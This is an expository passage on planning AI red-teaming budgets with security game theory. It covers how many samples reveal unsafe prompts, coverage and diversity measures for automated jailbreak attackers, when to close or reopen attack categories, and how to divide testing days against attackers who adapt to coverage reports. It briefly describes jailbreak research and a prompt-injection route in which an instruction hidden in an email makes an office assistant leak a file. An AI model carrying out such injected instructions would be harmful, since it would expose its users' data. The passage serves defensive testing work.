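A team that can't collect thousands of answers to every prompt has to choose which prompts to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater studied this choice in September 2026, using 5,694 harmful or risky prompts and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected five answers to each prompt, then a separate set of 150.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
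|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the set of 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Sampling five answers per prompt was enough to measure the overall failure rate, but it missed many of the prompts that could fail. A prompt that fails 2 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of giving five clean answers, so five samples will usually miss it. The chance that it gives 150 clean answers is only 5 percent.

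Using only the results of the short test, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning. They then ranked the clean prompts by predicted risk. For Qwen, the tenth ranked riskiest contained 25.4 percent of the hidden failures, about 2.5 times what a random tenth would contain. For Gemma, it contained 18.7 percent.

A planner can get most of this benefit without training anything. Compared with random selection, choosing the clean prompts most similar in meaning to known failures found 2.4 times as many hidden failures for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma. Choosing the longest prompts did worse than random selection for Qwen.

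An empty category has no failures to compare with, so the planner would have to use failures from related categories. The study offers some support for this, since the program always made its predictions for groups of prompts it had not seen in training. But those groups came from the same collection as the training prompts, and about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the tenth of prompts that the program rated riskiest. Broadwater and Broadwater stress that a low predicted risk does not certify a prompt as safe.

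### Measuring the range of successful attacks

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, developed measures for automated attacks that go beyond the success rate. Their attacker model reads a policy, which describes a type of forbidden content such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and writes thousands of prompts meant to violate it. They use 14 policies and three measures:

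- **Coverage** is the share of policies for which the attacker finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 attempts. In tests with several languages, each policy counts separately in each language.
- **Diversity** is the average number of topics among the successful prompts for a policy, using up to 1,000 prompts. A program groups the prompts by meaning to count the topics.
- **Fidelity** indicates how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. A language model trained on real prompts measures how predictable the attack prompts are, and more predictable prompts score higher.

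To remove near-copies before calculating coverage, Hu and colleagues compare the pairs of neighbouring tokens in two prompts. They divide the number of pairs the prompts share by the number of distinct pairs across both, and reject a new prompt if the result is one third or more. For example, two prompts with 20 distinct pairs each would be too similar if they shared ten, because they would have 30 distinct pairs between them and 10/30 is one third.

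This measure of coverage depends on attacks succeeding, so it can't show how thoroughly the team tested a category where attacks failed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the first version of the attacker covered nine of the 14 policies (64.3 percent). After Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on its successes in those nine, it covered 13 (92.9 percent). The low success rate in four of the other five policies had therefore been due to a weak attacker, though a planner might have taken it as evidence that the model was fairly safe in those areas.

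Improving one measure can make another worse. When Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on a more varied set of successes, the average number of topics rose from 182 to 346, but coverage fell to 85.9 percent. They chose the thresholds by hand and do not claim that the same values suit every system. A planner can still use the topic count and the similarity check on failed attempts to see whether a category with no successful attacks was tested with 300 different attacks or with a few repeated many times.

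### When to stop and when to reopen

The planner can close a category for the current version of the system when four conditions hold:

1. Testers found most of the planted weaknesses, including some of every kind.
2. A second team with different methods found no serious new weakness.
3. Since the last repair, the team has made enough varied attempts without a success.
4. Another day of testing would probably prevent more loss in a different category.

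The rule of three gives a number for the third condition. If n independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on exposure is about 3 × stake / n, so the required number of attempts is

n = 3 × stake / highest acceptable exposure

In the running example, suppose the developer will accept an exposure of 0.25 in any category. Help with cyberattacks (A) has a stake of 100, so it needs 1,200 failed attempts. Prompt injection (B) needs 960 and abusive text (C) needs 300. Near-copies should count as one attempt. The formula treats each attack as a single try, so the planner needs many more failed attempts if attackers can try repeatedly.

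A category that keeps producing successful attacks can't meet the third condition. If engineers can't fix the weaknesses behind those attacks, the planner should move its remaining testing days to other categories and tell whoever decides on the release how much exposure is left. Closed categories keep their minimum share of testing so the team can notice if it closed one too early.

The planner should reopen a category if any of these things happens:

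- The developer changes the model or a safeguard that affects the category.
- The system gets new tools, data or permissions.
- Someone discovers a new method of attack.
- A real attack succeeds.

After the system changes, earlier failed attempts no longer count towards n, because the team made them against a different version. The stake may have changed too. A category can stay closed if engineers can show that the change could not affect it. For example, a new document filter that never processes ordinary chat messages could not affect attacks made only through those messages.

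Repairs are also a reason to test again, with new attacks as well as the old ones. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software. They examined 524 periods in which the original attack had stopped working and the software did not change. Another attack succeeded in 92 of them (18 percent). Many of the periods came from the same sessions, and some involved unfinished repairs, so this rate may not apply elsewhere.

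How much a second round finds depends on whether the attackers adapt. *ARES* (2026), a method for finding and repairing weaknesses in language models, reports that the rate of discovery fell from 63.5 to 4.3 percent after one repair. The remaining failures were different, and often involved complex reasoning or requests that were hard to classify as harmful. Hu and colleagues put a model through two rounds of safety training. Their original attacker's success rate fell from 21.1 to 13.7 percent, but an attacker they retrained after each round still succeeded 39.4 percent of the time, down from 48.4.

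After a repair or an update, the team should rerun its known attacks and then give testers time to develop new ones against the changed system. A single confirmed success fully reopens the category. If the required number of new attempts all fail, the planner can close it again. For each closed category, the planner should record the version tested, the methods used and the number of distinct attempts, whether or not the developer publishes this information.

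## Dividing the budget when attackers read the coverage report

The best division of the 60 tester-days against fixed attackers leaves exposures of 22.9 for help with cyberattacks (A), 15.2 for prompt injection through documents (B) and 9.1 for abusive text (C). An attacker who roughly estimates these exposures from the day counts in a coverage report, and who wants to do as much damage as possible, will always choose A. The developer will then lose 22.9 per attack on average, instead of the 13.7 that the planner expected.

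### The security game

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) formally defines this kind of problem. A defender has too few resources, such as patrols, to cover every target, and an attacker picks one target to attack. Each side then gets a payoff that depends on which target was attacked and whether it was covered. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

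If the defender covers a target with probability c, an attack there gives the defender an average payoff of

c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered)

and the attacker's average payoff has the same form. In the Stackelberg version, the defender commits to a coverage probability for every target. The attacker sees these probabilities, though not where the patrols will be on a given day, and makes the best reply, which is to attack the target with the highest average payoff. The defender chooses the commitment whose best reply does the least harm. If two targets are equally attractive, the usual convention is that the attacker picks the one the defender prefers. A tiny change in coverage is generally enough to make this true.

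In red-teaming, the targets are attack categories and protection is a matter of degree. The residual vulnerability after x days of testing and repair, v(x), takes the place of 1 − c:

defender's expected loss = stake × v(x)

attacker's expected gain = value of success to the attacker × v(x)

An attacker needs to know only how the budget is divided and what they themselves want. The planner has the harder job of estimating what attackers want. The simplest assumption is that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, which game theorists call a zero-sum game. The attacker's gain and the defender's loss then both equal exposure, so the attacker does best by attacking the category where exposure is highest.

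### Lowering the highest exposure

Under this assumption, a day of testing reduces the loss only if it helps to lower the highest exposure. The planner can find the best division in four steps:

1. Calculate the starting exposure of each category.
2. Give days to the category with the highest exposure until it matches the second highest.
3. Divide further days between those two so that their exposures stay equal, until they match the third.
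4. Continue in this way until the budget runs out.

In the running example, A starts with an exposure of 80, B with 40 and C with 20. Bringing A down to 40 takes 13.9 days, and bringing both A and B down to 20 takes another 27.7 days, split equally between them. The remaining 18.4 days are split equally among all three. In total, A gets 33.9 days, B gets 20.0 and C gets 6.1. Under this equalised allocation, every category ends with an exposure of 14.7, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another.

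No other division of the 60 days can guarantee a smaller loss, because getting every exposure below 14.7 would take more than 33.9 days for A, more than 20.0 for B and more than 6.1 for C, which adds up to more than 60 days.

There is also a formula. If E is a category's starting exposure and θ is the common exposure at the end, the number of days for each funded category is

x = ln(E / θ) / r

and the planner adjusts θ until the days add up to the budget. A category whose starting exposure is already below θ gets nothing. With fewer than 41.6 days, for example, the planner would spend nothing on abusive text, even though half of all past attacks sought it. Attack shares do not appear anywhere in the calculation.

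The table compares the equalised allocation with the earlier divisions. These are calculations from invented inputs, not measurements of a real system.

| Division (days for A, B, C) | Exposure of A, B, C | Loss to a responding attacker | Loss to fixed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised (33.9, 20.0, 6.1) | 14.7, 14.7, 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| In proportion to starting exposure (34.3, 17.1, 8.6) | 14.4, 17.0, 13.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
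| Best for fixed attackers (25.0, 19.3, 15.7) | 22.9, 15.2, 9.1 | 22.9 | 13.7 |
| Equal (20, 20, 20) | 29.4, 14.7, 7.4 | 29.4 | 14.0 |
| In proportion to attack share (12, 18, 30) | 43.9, 16.3, 4.5 | 43.9 | 15.9 |

The equalised allocation has half the loss of equal division against a responding attacker. If the attackers turn out to be fixed, its loss is only about 1 higher than that of the best division. It also protects against mistakes about attack shares, because its loss is 14.7 whatever the shares are.

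The equalised allocation does not protect against errors in the estimated stakes or vulnerabilities. If the true stake for any one category is 50 percent higher than estimated, its actual exposure is 22.1, and an attacker who knows this will choose it. A planner who adopts this allocation should therefore spend less time estimating attack shares and more time checking the other inputs.

The gain over equal division can be larger than in this example. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), which presents software for problems where one side's choice depends on another's, includes a randomly generated security game. In that game, optimised coverage reduced the defender's expected loss by about 80 percent compared with uniform coverage. One random game is weak evidence of the typical reduction, but uniform coverage will usually do badly when targets differ a lot in value.

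### Budgets that grow

Equalising also works when protection increases by the same amount with each unit of effort. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) proves this for a defender with several sites. All sites that receive protection end at the same level of expected damage, and the sites that receive none were already at or below it.

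They also show that, with a single type of resource, a larger budget never reduces any site's allocation. This also holds in the running example, so a planner can start before knowing the final budget. If management approves 30 days now and 30 later, the planner gives A 21.9 of the first 30 days and B 8.1. Both figures are below the final allocations, so neither category will have received too many days.

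This can fail when there are two types of resource, such as human testers and automated tools. In an example from the same paper, the defender starts with one unit of one resource and uses it at the more valuable site. Two units of a second resource then arrive. If the first unit stays where it is, the best remaining plan leaves expected damage of 0.68 at both sites. Moving it to the other site would leave only 0.4. A developer can't reassign tester-days already worked, so one who expects an automated tool halfway through should plan for both resources from the start.

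### Categories that are slow to repair

The rules for fixed and responding attackers can differ much more than they do in the table. In the earlier case where each day of work on prompt injection removes only 1 percent of the remaining vulnerability, the best division against fixed attackers spends no days on it. A responding attacker would then choose prompt injection every time, and the loss would be 40.

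The equalised allocation gives prompt injection 38.4 of the 60 days, cyberattacks 21.6 and abusive text none, for a loss of 27.2. Slow repairs are a reason to spend fewer days on a category if attackers don't adapt to the coverage report, but often more if they do.

If the attackers turn out to be fixed, the loss under this allocation is 23.6 per attack, a third more than the 17.6 under the best allocation for fixed attackers. The planner should therefore look for a way to avoid choosing between the two. If the developer limits what the assistant can do after reading a document, and this halves the stake, the equalised loss falls from 27.2 to 15.9 with no extra testing.

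If no amount of work can bring one category's exposure below 20, the loss to a responding attacker will be at least 20 however the budget is divided. Reducing the other exposures far below 20 will not help, so the money may be better spent on access controls or on removing the feature.

### Attackers who cannot see the division

An attacker may never see a coverage report, or may not believe it. Korzhyk and colleagues asked what a defender should do when it doesn't know whether attackers can observe its defences. If they can't, the two sides in effect choose at the same time, and the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

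In a zero-sum game, the planner's best division of the budget is the same whether or not the attacker can see it. In the running example, an attacker who can't see the division but expects a sensible planner would choose each category one third of the time. The planner's best response to those attack shares is the equalised allocation. If the attacker favoured any category more than this, the planner could gain by moving days there.

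Korzhyk and colleagues show that this agreement extends to many security games that aren't zero-sum. If a resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group, then the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium plan when the attacker sees nothing. A planner in such a game can divide the budget without knowing whether attackers will read the report.

The result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets, and in their experiments it often did. This matters for AI systems because someone with an account can try all three categories in an afternoon. When r is the same in every category, the equalised allocation also gives the lowest total loss from one attack in each category. But in the example with slow repairs, the equalised allocation leaves a total loss of 74.5, while spending nothing on prompt injection lowers it to 57.9. A planner who expects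 attackers to try every category should minimise the sum of the exposures instead of the highest one.

### When a lottery helps

Choosing the number of testing days at random, much as airport guards vary their patrols, would increase the loss with the vulnerability curve in the running example. Suppose the planner tosses a coin and gives prompt injection either 40 days or none. Its exposure will be 5.4 or 40, for an average of 22.7. Giving it 20 days for certain leaves 14.7, so the coin toss is worse even if attackers never learn the result. This is because the first days of testing reduce exposure the most, so losing all 20 days adds more exposure than another 20 days would remove.

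In *Choosing What to Protect*, a report on defence against terrorism, Bier (2005) reaches the same conclusion for any protection with smoothly diminishing returns. Bier gives air marshals as the exception. If half a marshal gave at least half the protection of a whole one, it might be best to put a fraction of a marshal on every flight. But marshals can't be divided, so it is better to hide which flights carry them.

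A testing campaign can also be indivisible. Suppose a 30-day campaign secures a category completely and anything shorter achieves nothing. The 60-day budget is then enough for two campaigns. If attackers can see which categories the planner chose, the planner's best choice is to secure A and B. Attackers will then target C, causing a loss of 20.

If the planner can keep the choice secret, a random draw does better. The planner puts seven slips in a hat, one marked A, two marked B and four marked C, and leaves out whichever category is drawn. A is then secure with probability 6/7 (0.86), B with probability 5/7 (0.71) and C with probability 3/7 (0.43). An attack on A succeeds only if A was left out, so its expected loss is 80 × 1/7, or 11.4. The expected loss is also 11.4 for B (40 × 2/7) and C (20 × 4/7), so knowing how many slips of each kind were in the hat doesn't help the attacker.

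These probabilities come from the same principle as the equalised allocation. If c is the chance that a category is secured, the planner sets (1 − c) × E to the same value in every category in the draw and makes the probabilities add up to the number of campaigns. Sometimes a category should be left out of the draw. With only one campaign, for example, the calculation for all three categories gives C a negative probability, so the planner should leave C out and secure A two thirds of the time and B one third. The loss is then 26.7, compared with 40 if the planner openly secured A.

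For a long list of targets, *Designing the Game to Play* (2018) gives a version of the ORIGAMI algorithm that quickly finds how many to include in the draw. It ranks the targets by their value to the attacker and starts with the top half. The draw contains too many targets if a probability comes out negative, and too few if the attacker would do better with the next target on the list. The algorithm keeps halving the range until neither is true.

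A secret draw is risky because the result may leak. An attacker who learns which category the planner left out will attack it, and the expected loss rises to 34.3, compared with 20 from an open choice. The draw with seven slips is better than the open choice only if the chance of a leak is below 37.5 percent.

In red-teaming, that chance may be high even if nobody talks. Guards can change their patrol every day, which makes yesterday's schedule useless. But the results of a testing campaign last until the next version of the system, so attackers can find the unsecured category by trying all three. Random draws are probably more useful for work the developer repeats often, such as choosing which conversations to review each week.

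### Attackers who want something else

So far we have assumed that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. Real attackers may want money, attention or a particular piece of data, and their gains don't necessarily match the developer's losses. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) analyses a defender who doesn't know what the attacker values. The simplest version has two targets. The defender has a probability distribution over the attacker's values and divides a budget between the targets. Spending on a target reduces the chance that an attack on it succeeds. The attacker sees how the budget was divided and chooses the target where value multiplied by chance of success is higher.

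Protecting one target therefore makes an attack on the other more likely. Bier and colleagues show that, as a result, the defender should sometimes leave a target undefended, and sometimes prefer a target to be more vulnerable even if a repair would cost nothing.

The first result is less surprising than the second. If one target is worth much less than another and is unlikely to attract attackers, a budget, especially a small one, will do more good elsewhere. In her 2005 report, Bier uses this result to criticise a US rule that guaranteed every state a minimum share of counterterrorism grants. A county official in Washington State complained that the county had received equipment nobody there would use, when Seattle needed it more.

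To illustrate the second result with the running example, suppose attackers only want to show that they can beat the safeguards, so they value success equally in every category and choose the one with the highest residual vulnerability. Under the equalised allocation, the residual vulnerabilities are 0.15 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.59 for C, so the attackers choose C and the loss is 14.7.

A planner who was sure of this motive could do better with about 23.1 days for A, 13.7 for B and 23.1 for C, which brings all three vulnerabilities to 0.25. Moving a few minutes of work from C to the other two makes C the weakest by a tiny margin, so attackers still choose it and the loss is only 6.3. If a free repair then reduced the vulnerability of abusive text to 0.1, attackers would switch to prompt injection or cyberattacks and the loss would rise to at least 20, so the developer would be better off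 without the repair.

This plan depends heavily on knowing the attackers' motive. If they instead want to do damage, they will choose A, and the loss will be 25.2. The planner gains 8.4 by guessing right and loses 10.4 by guessing wrong, so the plan is worth adopting only if the guess has more than about a 55 percent chance of being right. The equalised allocation never loses more than 14.7, whatever the attackers want, because no category has a higher exposure.

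Experts may be able to reduce the uncertainty about attackers' preferences. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, ask experts to rank options and then infer how much weight attackers give to each attribute of a target. A planner could ask people who study online abuse or cybercrime to rank attack categories in the same way. Ranking is easier than quantifying attackers' motives, though experts can still be wrong about what those motives are.

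### Why not to keep a category weak on purpose

A developer could use these results to justify leaving abusive text easy to obtain, so that attackers waste their time on it. One objection is that the people who receive the abuse would be harmed so that everyone else is protected. They did not agree to this, and the developer's estimate of the stake may leave out much of the harm to them.

The plan also assumes that attackers treat the categories as substitutes. If attackers have fixed and different aims, the plan makes harassment easier without diverting anyone from more serious attacks. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers, for example, will not settle for insults.

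Attackers could also use an unrepaired weakness in the model's defenses against abusive text requests to practice for cyberattacks, if the same prompts work in both categories. Users who learned that a developer had held back a free repair would have good reason to distrust its other decisions.

Categories need not all get the same protection. The equalised allocation gives abusive text only 6.1 days because the other two categories are more dangerous, and a developer can defend that choice openly. Refusing a repair that uses none of the budget is much harder to defend. If a developer wants to draw attackers away from real targets, a decoy is a better way. Bier describes how computer-security teams set up machines that appear to hold valuable information but do not, which can waste an attacker's time without exposing anyone.

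### Separate teams and long lists

Because defending one target can push attackers to another, it also matters who controls the budget. Bier and colleagues find that one defender protecting all the targets does better than several who each protect their own. Separate defenders count it as a success when an attacker moves to somebody else's target, so together they spend too much. Bier suggests that when the US Postal Service made its mail more secure, it may have shifted some of the risk to private carriers such as Federal Express.

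This is an argument for letting one planner in a company move tester-days between product teams. Nobody can move them between companies. A developer that makes its model harder to misuse may send some attackers to a competitor's model. If that happens, its incident figures will improve more than public safety does.

Bier also considers a defender who can choose how much to spend and has a very large number of similar targets. As the number grows, the chance of an attack on any one of them approaches zero, and eventually none is worth defending individually. It may then be better to make every attack harder to carry out. For an AI developer, that could mean verifying customers' identities or closing accounts after repeated abuse. These measures affect every category, including those the planner didn't think of.

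### Attackers who choose how hard to try

In Bier and colleagues' model, attackers choose where to attack but not how much effort to make. *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) treats the attacker's resources as another unknown and makes the chance of success depend on both sides' effort. This seems more realistic for AI systems, where one attacker may type a few prompts and another may run an automated search for a week.

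Majumdar and Chavan model the attacker's effort for one vulnerability at a time, as a race. The attacker pays to search for the vulnerability while the defender tries to find and close it first. If the attacker wins, they benefit until the defender repairs the damage. Let m be the defender's rate of discovery before an attack and μ the rate of repair after one. The attacker gives up if m × μ reaches

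T = (attacker's gain per day × discoveries per unit of search effort) / cost per unit of search effort

Below that threshold, the chance that the attacker wins the race is

1 − √(mμ / T)

If m × μ is a quarter of the threshold, the attacker wins half the time. Doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate reduces this to 29 percent. But doubling the repair rate also halves the length of each successful attack, so the expected time under attack falls by 71 percent, compared with 41 percent for doubling the discovery rate. Before adding tester-days, a planner should find out what the same money would achieve in incident response. Faster repair is less useful for harms that happen immediately and can't be reversed, such as the release of a customer's private data.

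Majumdar and Chavan also show that a defender may reasonably stop short of the threshold, since deterring every attack can cost more than the losses it prevents. The race concerns a single vulnerability, so it gives no rule for dividing days between categories. Their formulas are theoretical, and their numerical experiments illustrate the model without data on real attackers.

### A proposal for assigning evaluators

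Kim and colleagues propose a security game for allocating reviewers to evaluate an AI system. The targets are areas of use, such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be common but are usually mild, while medical errors may be rarer and much more harmful. The evaluating organisation has a limited supply of reviewers, including human experts and weaker AI models, which differ in cost and skill. The game would determine how much effort each area gets, and the reviewers would then use red-teaming and other methods in each area. The organisation could repeat the process after release.

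The proposal comes without experiments, so there is no evidence yet that it would find more failures or prevent more harm than a simpler rule. Kim and colleagues list several obstacles themselves:

- The payoffs should reflect rare and severe failures instead of average error, and they will change as models and attackers change.
- Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and nobody has a common way to represent them as resources in one game.
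- Many tasks combine several steps, which makes it unclear what should count as a target.
- Logs of jailbreaks and red-team exercises provide little data for learning how attackers choose.

Two other parts of the proposal call for caution. In the proposal, the adversary in the game can represent uncertainty about where failures will occur, as well as a real attacker. But accidental failures don't shift toward the area with the fewest reviewers, and planning as though they did can be wasteful, as the extra third in the example with slow repairs shows. The proposal also favours randomised audits. These help when a review is all-or-nothing or when attackers could exploit a predictable schedule, but a fixed division does better if each extra hour of review achieves a little less than the one before.

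*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan and Chin, 2026) studies an attacker who must get past a series of controls and can switch routes after a failure. For example, someone who wants an office assistant to leak a file might hide an instruction in an email or a shared document, then need to get past a check on outgoing messages. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the network of controls. Tan and Chin prove that, for networks built from steps in sequence and alternative routes, the attacker can simply score every available control and try the one with the highest score. This makes it practical to calculate the attacker's best plan exactly and improve the defences step by step. A planner would still need to know the routes and the chance of getting past each control, which are hard to estimate when the target is a language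 model.

### An implemented case from operating systems

*VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) uses a security game to divide a testing budget, though for ordinary software. A reasoning model directs a search for vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. In each round, the system chooses which parts of the code to examine, which tools to use and how long to run them. It then updates its estimate of where the vulnerabilities are and solves the game again. The attacker in the game may be a well-resourced group, an opportunist or an insider, and chooses the most rewarding path through the code given where the system has searched.

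The main test used 847 known vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2025. The system searched old versions of the code that still contained them. The table shows the severity of confirmed findings per unit of budget.

| Way of directing the search | Severity found per unit of budget |
|---|---|
| Equal budget for every file | 0.31 |
| Several AI agents without the game | 0.81 |
| Full system | 1.13 |
| Full system, with a bandit rule instead of the game | 0.89 |
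| Full system, without updating its estimates | 0.78 |

The fourth row is the most relevant comparison, because it changes only the rule for dividing the budget. The bandit rule favours places that could plausibly have the highest payoff, given the results so far. Replacing the game with this rule reduced the score by 21 percent. The score fell further, by 31 percent, when the system stopped updating its estimates. A team that can make only one of these improvements should probably start by updating its plan as results arrive.

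The calculations also appear practical. Mishra estimates that a game with 500 files, 50 attack paths and three types of attacker takes less than five seconds to solve. A planner with a handful of attack categories can do the calculations in a spreadsheet.

The evidence on protection is much weaker. This is a single-author preprint, and its main results concern vulnerabilities that people had already found, which may be easier to find than the rest. Mishra also describes searches of current code but reports no separate results for them. The system reduced the attacker's expected payoff by 68 percent, compared with 18 percent for an equal budget, but that attacker is part of the model, and the system was designed to anticipate its behaviour. No real attacker saw how the system had divided its budget and chose a target in response.

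## Predicting how far real attackers will shift

The equalised allocation is designed for attackers who always move to the category with the highest exposure, while the best division for fixed attackers assumes that they never move. Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between.

Several things can keep an attacker in one category. Many attackers will never read a coverage report, so they will learn about the defences only when their attempts fail. Some lack the skill to switch. A person who can talk a chatbot into writing insults may have no way to get a malicious document in front of somebody else's assistant. Others want one particular harm, so someone who wants threatening messages to send to a former partner has no reason to switch to malware.

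Attackers who do read the report may also choose badly, because the number of testing days is only a rough guide to exposure. If they pick the category with the fewest days, they will choose abusive text (C) in the running example, under both the equalised allocation and the best division for fixed attackers. The loss is 14.7 under the first and 9.1 under the second, which is less than the 13.7 that fixed attackers would cause.

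### A mixture of fixed and responding attackers

The simplest model of a partial response assumes that each attacker either responds fully or doesn't respond at all. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, analyse this case. If q is the chance that an attacker responds, the expected loss is

q × highest exposure + (1 − q) × (sum of attack share × exposure)

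Under the best division for fixed attackers, this loss rises steadily from 13.7 when q is 0 to 22.9 when q is 1. Under the equalised allocation it is always 14.7. The equalised allocation is therefore better once q, the chance of a responding attacker, exceeds about 0.11. This threshold is low because the equalised allocation adds only about 1 to the loss if no attackers respond, but reduces it by about 8 if they all do.

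Here q refers to attacks, so a person who makes a hundred attacks counts a hundred times. Responding attackers also seem likely to be more dangerous than the others, since people who study a developer's reports are probably more skilled. If their attacks do twice as much harm on average, the break-even point falls to about 6 percent.

A planner with an estimate of q can also minimise the formula directly. If q is 0.2, the best division puts about 32 days on help with cyberattacks (A), 18 on prompt injection through documents (B) and 10 on abusive text. The loss is 14.6, compared with 14.7 for the equalised allocation and 15.5 for the best division for fixed attackers. When q is below one third, fixed attackers seek abusive text often enough to justify a few extra days on it. Once q reaches one third, the equalised allocation is the best division, because moving a day to abusive text would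 add at least as much loss from responding attackers as it saves from fixed ones. In this example, a precise estimate of q helps a planner very little if they already know that q is above 11 percent.

The break-even point can be much higher. If work on prompt injection removes only 1 percent of the remaining vulnerability per day, the equalised allocation requires 38 days of that work, and the break-even point rises to about 32 percent.

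Shan and Zhuang found a similar range with more realistic numbers. They divided a budget of $675 million, the size of a US counterterrorism grant programme in 2004, among 47 urban areas. Expected property losses from terrorism ranged from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno. They tried 12 combinations of three assumptions about how well spending works and four about which cities fixed attackers prefer.

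In the case least favourable to game theory, fixed attackers strike only New York and Chicago. A defender who counts on this spends the whole budget on those two cities and expects to lose about $7.5 million. But an attacker who responds to the defences will choose San Francisco, which is unprotected, and the expected loss is then $57 million. A defender who assumes that attackers respond protects six cities and expects to lose $20.9 million to either kind of attacker. The first plan is better only if the chance of a responding attacker is below 27 percent. In the other 11 cases, this break-even point was lower. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget from nothing to $2 billion, the break-even point stayed below 42 percent, although they acknowledge that it can exceed 50 percent in extreme cases.

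Their model assumes that the defender knows the fixed attackers' attack shares exactly. A planner for an AI system will usually have only poor estimates of these shares. This is another reason to prefer the equalised allocation, which doesn't use them.

### Attackers who choose imprecisely

Quantal response is a model in which people choose better options more often, but don't always choose the best one. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, describe it as one of several ways that researchers have represented imperfect human choices. In its usual form, the probability of an attack on a category is proportional to

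exp(λ × exposure)

The constant λ measures how sensitive attackers are to differences in exposure. If λ is 0, they choose categories at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the category with the highest exposure. With λ at 0.1, a category with 10 more points of exposure than another attracts about 2.7 times as many attacks. The value of λ depends on the scale used for the stakes, so a planner who set the largest stake at 1 instead of 100 would need a λ 100 times larger.

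Under equal division, the exposures in the running example are 29.4, 14.7 and 7.4. With λ at 0.1, the exponentials are about 19.0, 4.4 and 2.1. Dividing each by their total gives attack shares of 75 percent for A, 17 percent for B and 8 percent for C, and the expected loss is 25.1. The table compares this with the other models.

| Attackers | Equal division | Best for fixed attackers | Equalised |
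|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 14.0 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| 20 percent responding, the rest fixed | 17.1 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.1 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| All responding | 29.4 | 22.9 | 14.7 |

With quantal response, the equalised allocation is the best division in this example for every value of λ, including zero. Because r is the same everywhere, the product of the three exposures is the same however the planner divides the 60 days, so their average is lowest when all three are equal. If they are unequal, attackers who favour the higher ones raise the loss above the average.

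The usual formula doesn't account for attackers' habits. When λ is 0, it gives each category a third of the attacks, even if half of all past attacks sought abusive text. A planner can correct this by multiplying each exponential by the category's share of past attacks. With this correction and λ at 0.1, the loss is 22.6 for equal division and 16.8 for the best fixed-attacker division. The equalised allocation is better than the best fixed-attacker division once λ exceeds about 0.034. At that value, a 10-point rise in a category's exposure increases its attacks by about 40 percent relative to the others.

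Attackers may also misjudge the exposures. Qian and colleagues mention a later version of quantal response that uses people's subjective view of each option instead of its true expected value. That version would suit attackers who read a coverage report, because they see where the testers worked but have to guess what the testing achieved.

### Attackers who avoid risk

A risk-averse attacker prefers a likely small gain to an unlikely large one, even if both are worth the same on average. According to research cited by Qian and colleagues, terrorist planners behave this way because their groups have limited resources.

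In one example, a single guard protects two targets. A successful attack gains the attacker 1 at the first target and 2 at the second, and a failed attack loses them 1 at either. The standard solution guards the first target 40 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. The attacker's expected gain is then 0.2 at both, so under the model's assumptions they will pick the one the defender prefers, which is the second. But a risk-averse attacker will choose the first, where the chance of success is 60 percent instead of 40.

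This can hurt the defender badly if they have much more to lose at the first target. Suppose the defender loses 10 if an attack there succeeds and gains 1 if it fails. The defender then loses 5.6 on average. Guarding the first target all the time would send the attacker to the second, where the defender loses only 1.

Qian and colleagues also show that the defender can ignore the attacker's attitude to risk if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. In the running example, a cautious attacker would probably choose C, where attacks succeed most often, but the defender's expected loss would still be 14.7 because the equalised allocation makes it the same in every category.

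When the attacker and defender value the targets differently and the defender does not know how cautious the attacker is, Qian and colleagues have the defender prepare for the worst choice that any risk-averse attacker might make. The defender can rule out some choices. If the budget is divided equally, for example, an attack on A has the largest gain and a 29 percent chance of success, which no other category exceeds, so an attacker who values damage will choose A however cautious they are.

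It isn't clear how cautious attackers of AI systems are. Those who would lose a paid account or face arrest may avoid risky attempts, but an attacker with many disposable accounts has little reason to.

### Attackers who may stay away

*The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) adds the option of not attacking. The attacker incurs a fixed cost to attack at all, plus more for a larger attack, and doesn't attack if no target is worth the cost.

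This adds to the case for reducing the highest exposure. Suppose an attack in the running example takes effort that the attacker values at 16 points of exposure. Under the equalised allocation, no category has an exposure above 14.7, so a responding attacker gives up. Under the allocation that is best against fixed attackers, A still has an exposure of 22.9, so the attack goes ahead.

Mathews and Lowenberg also find that a defender who knows which of two targets the attacker values more should protect that one more heavily, even if the defender values the other more. They note that their model leaves out any attackers who want the prestige of beating a strong defence, and that extra protection could make a target more attractive to them. People who publish jailbreaks to show off may well behave this way, so reporting that a category was heavily tested could attract attacks to it.

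### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

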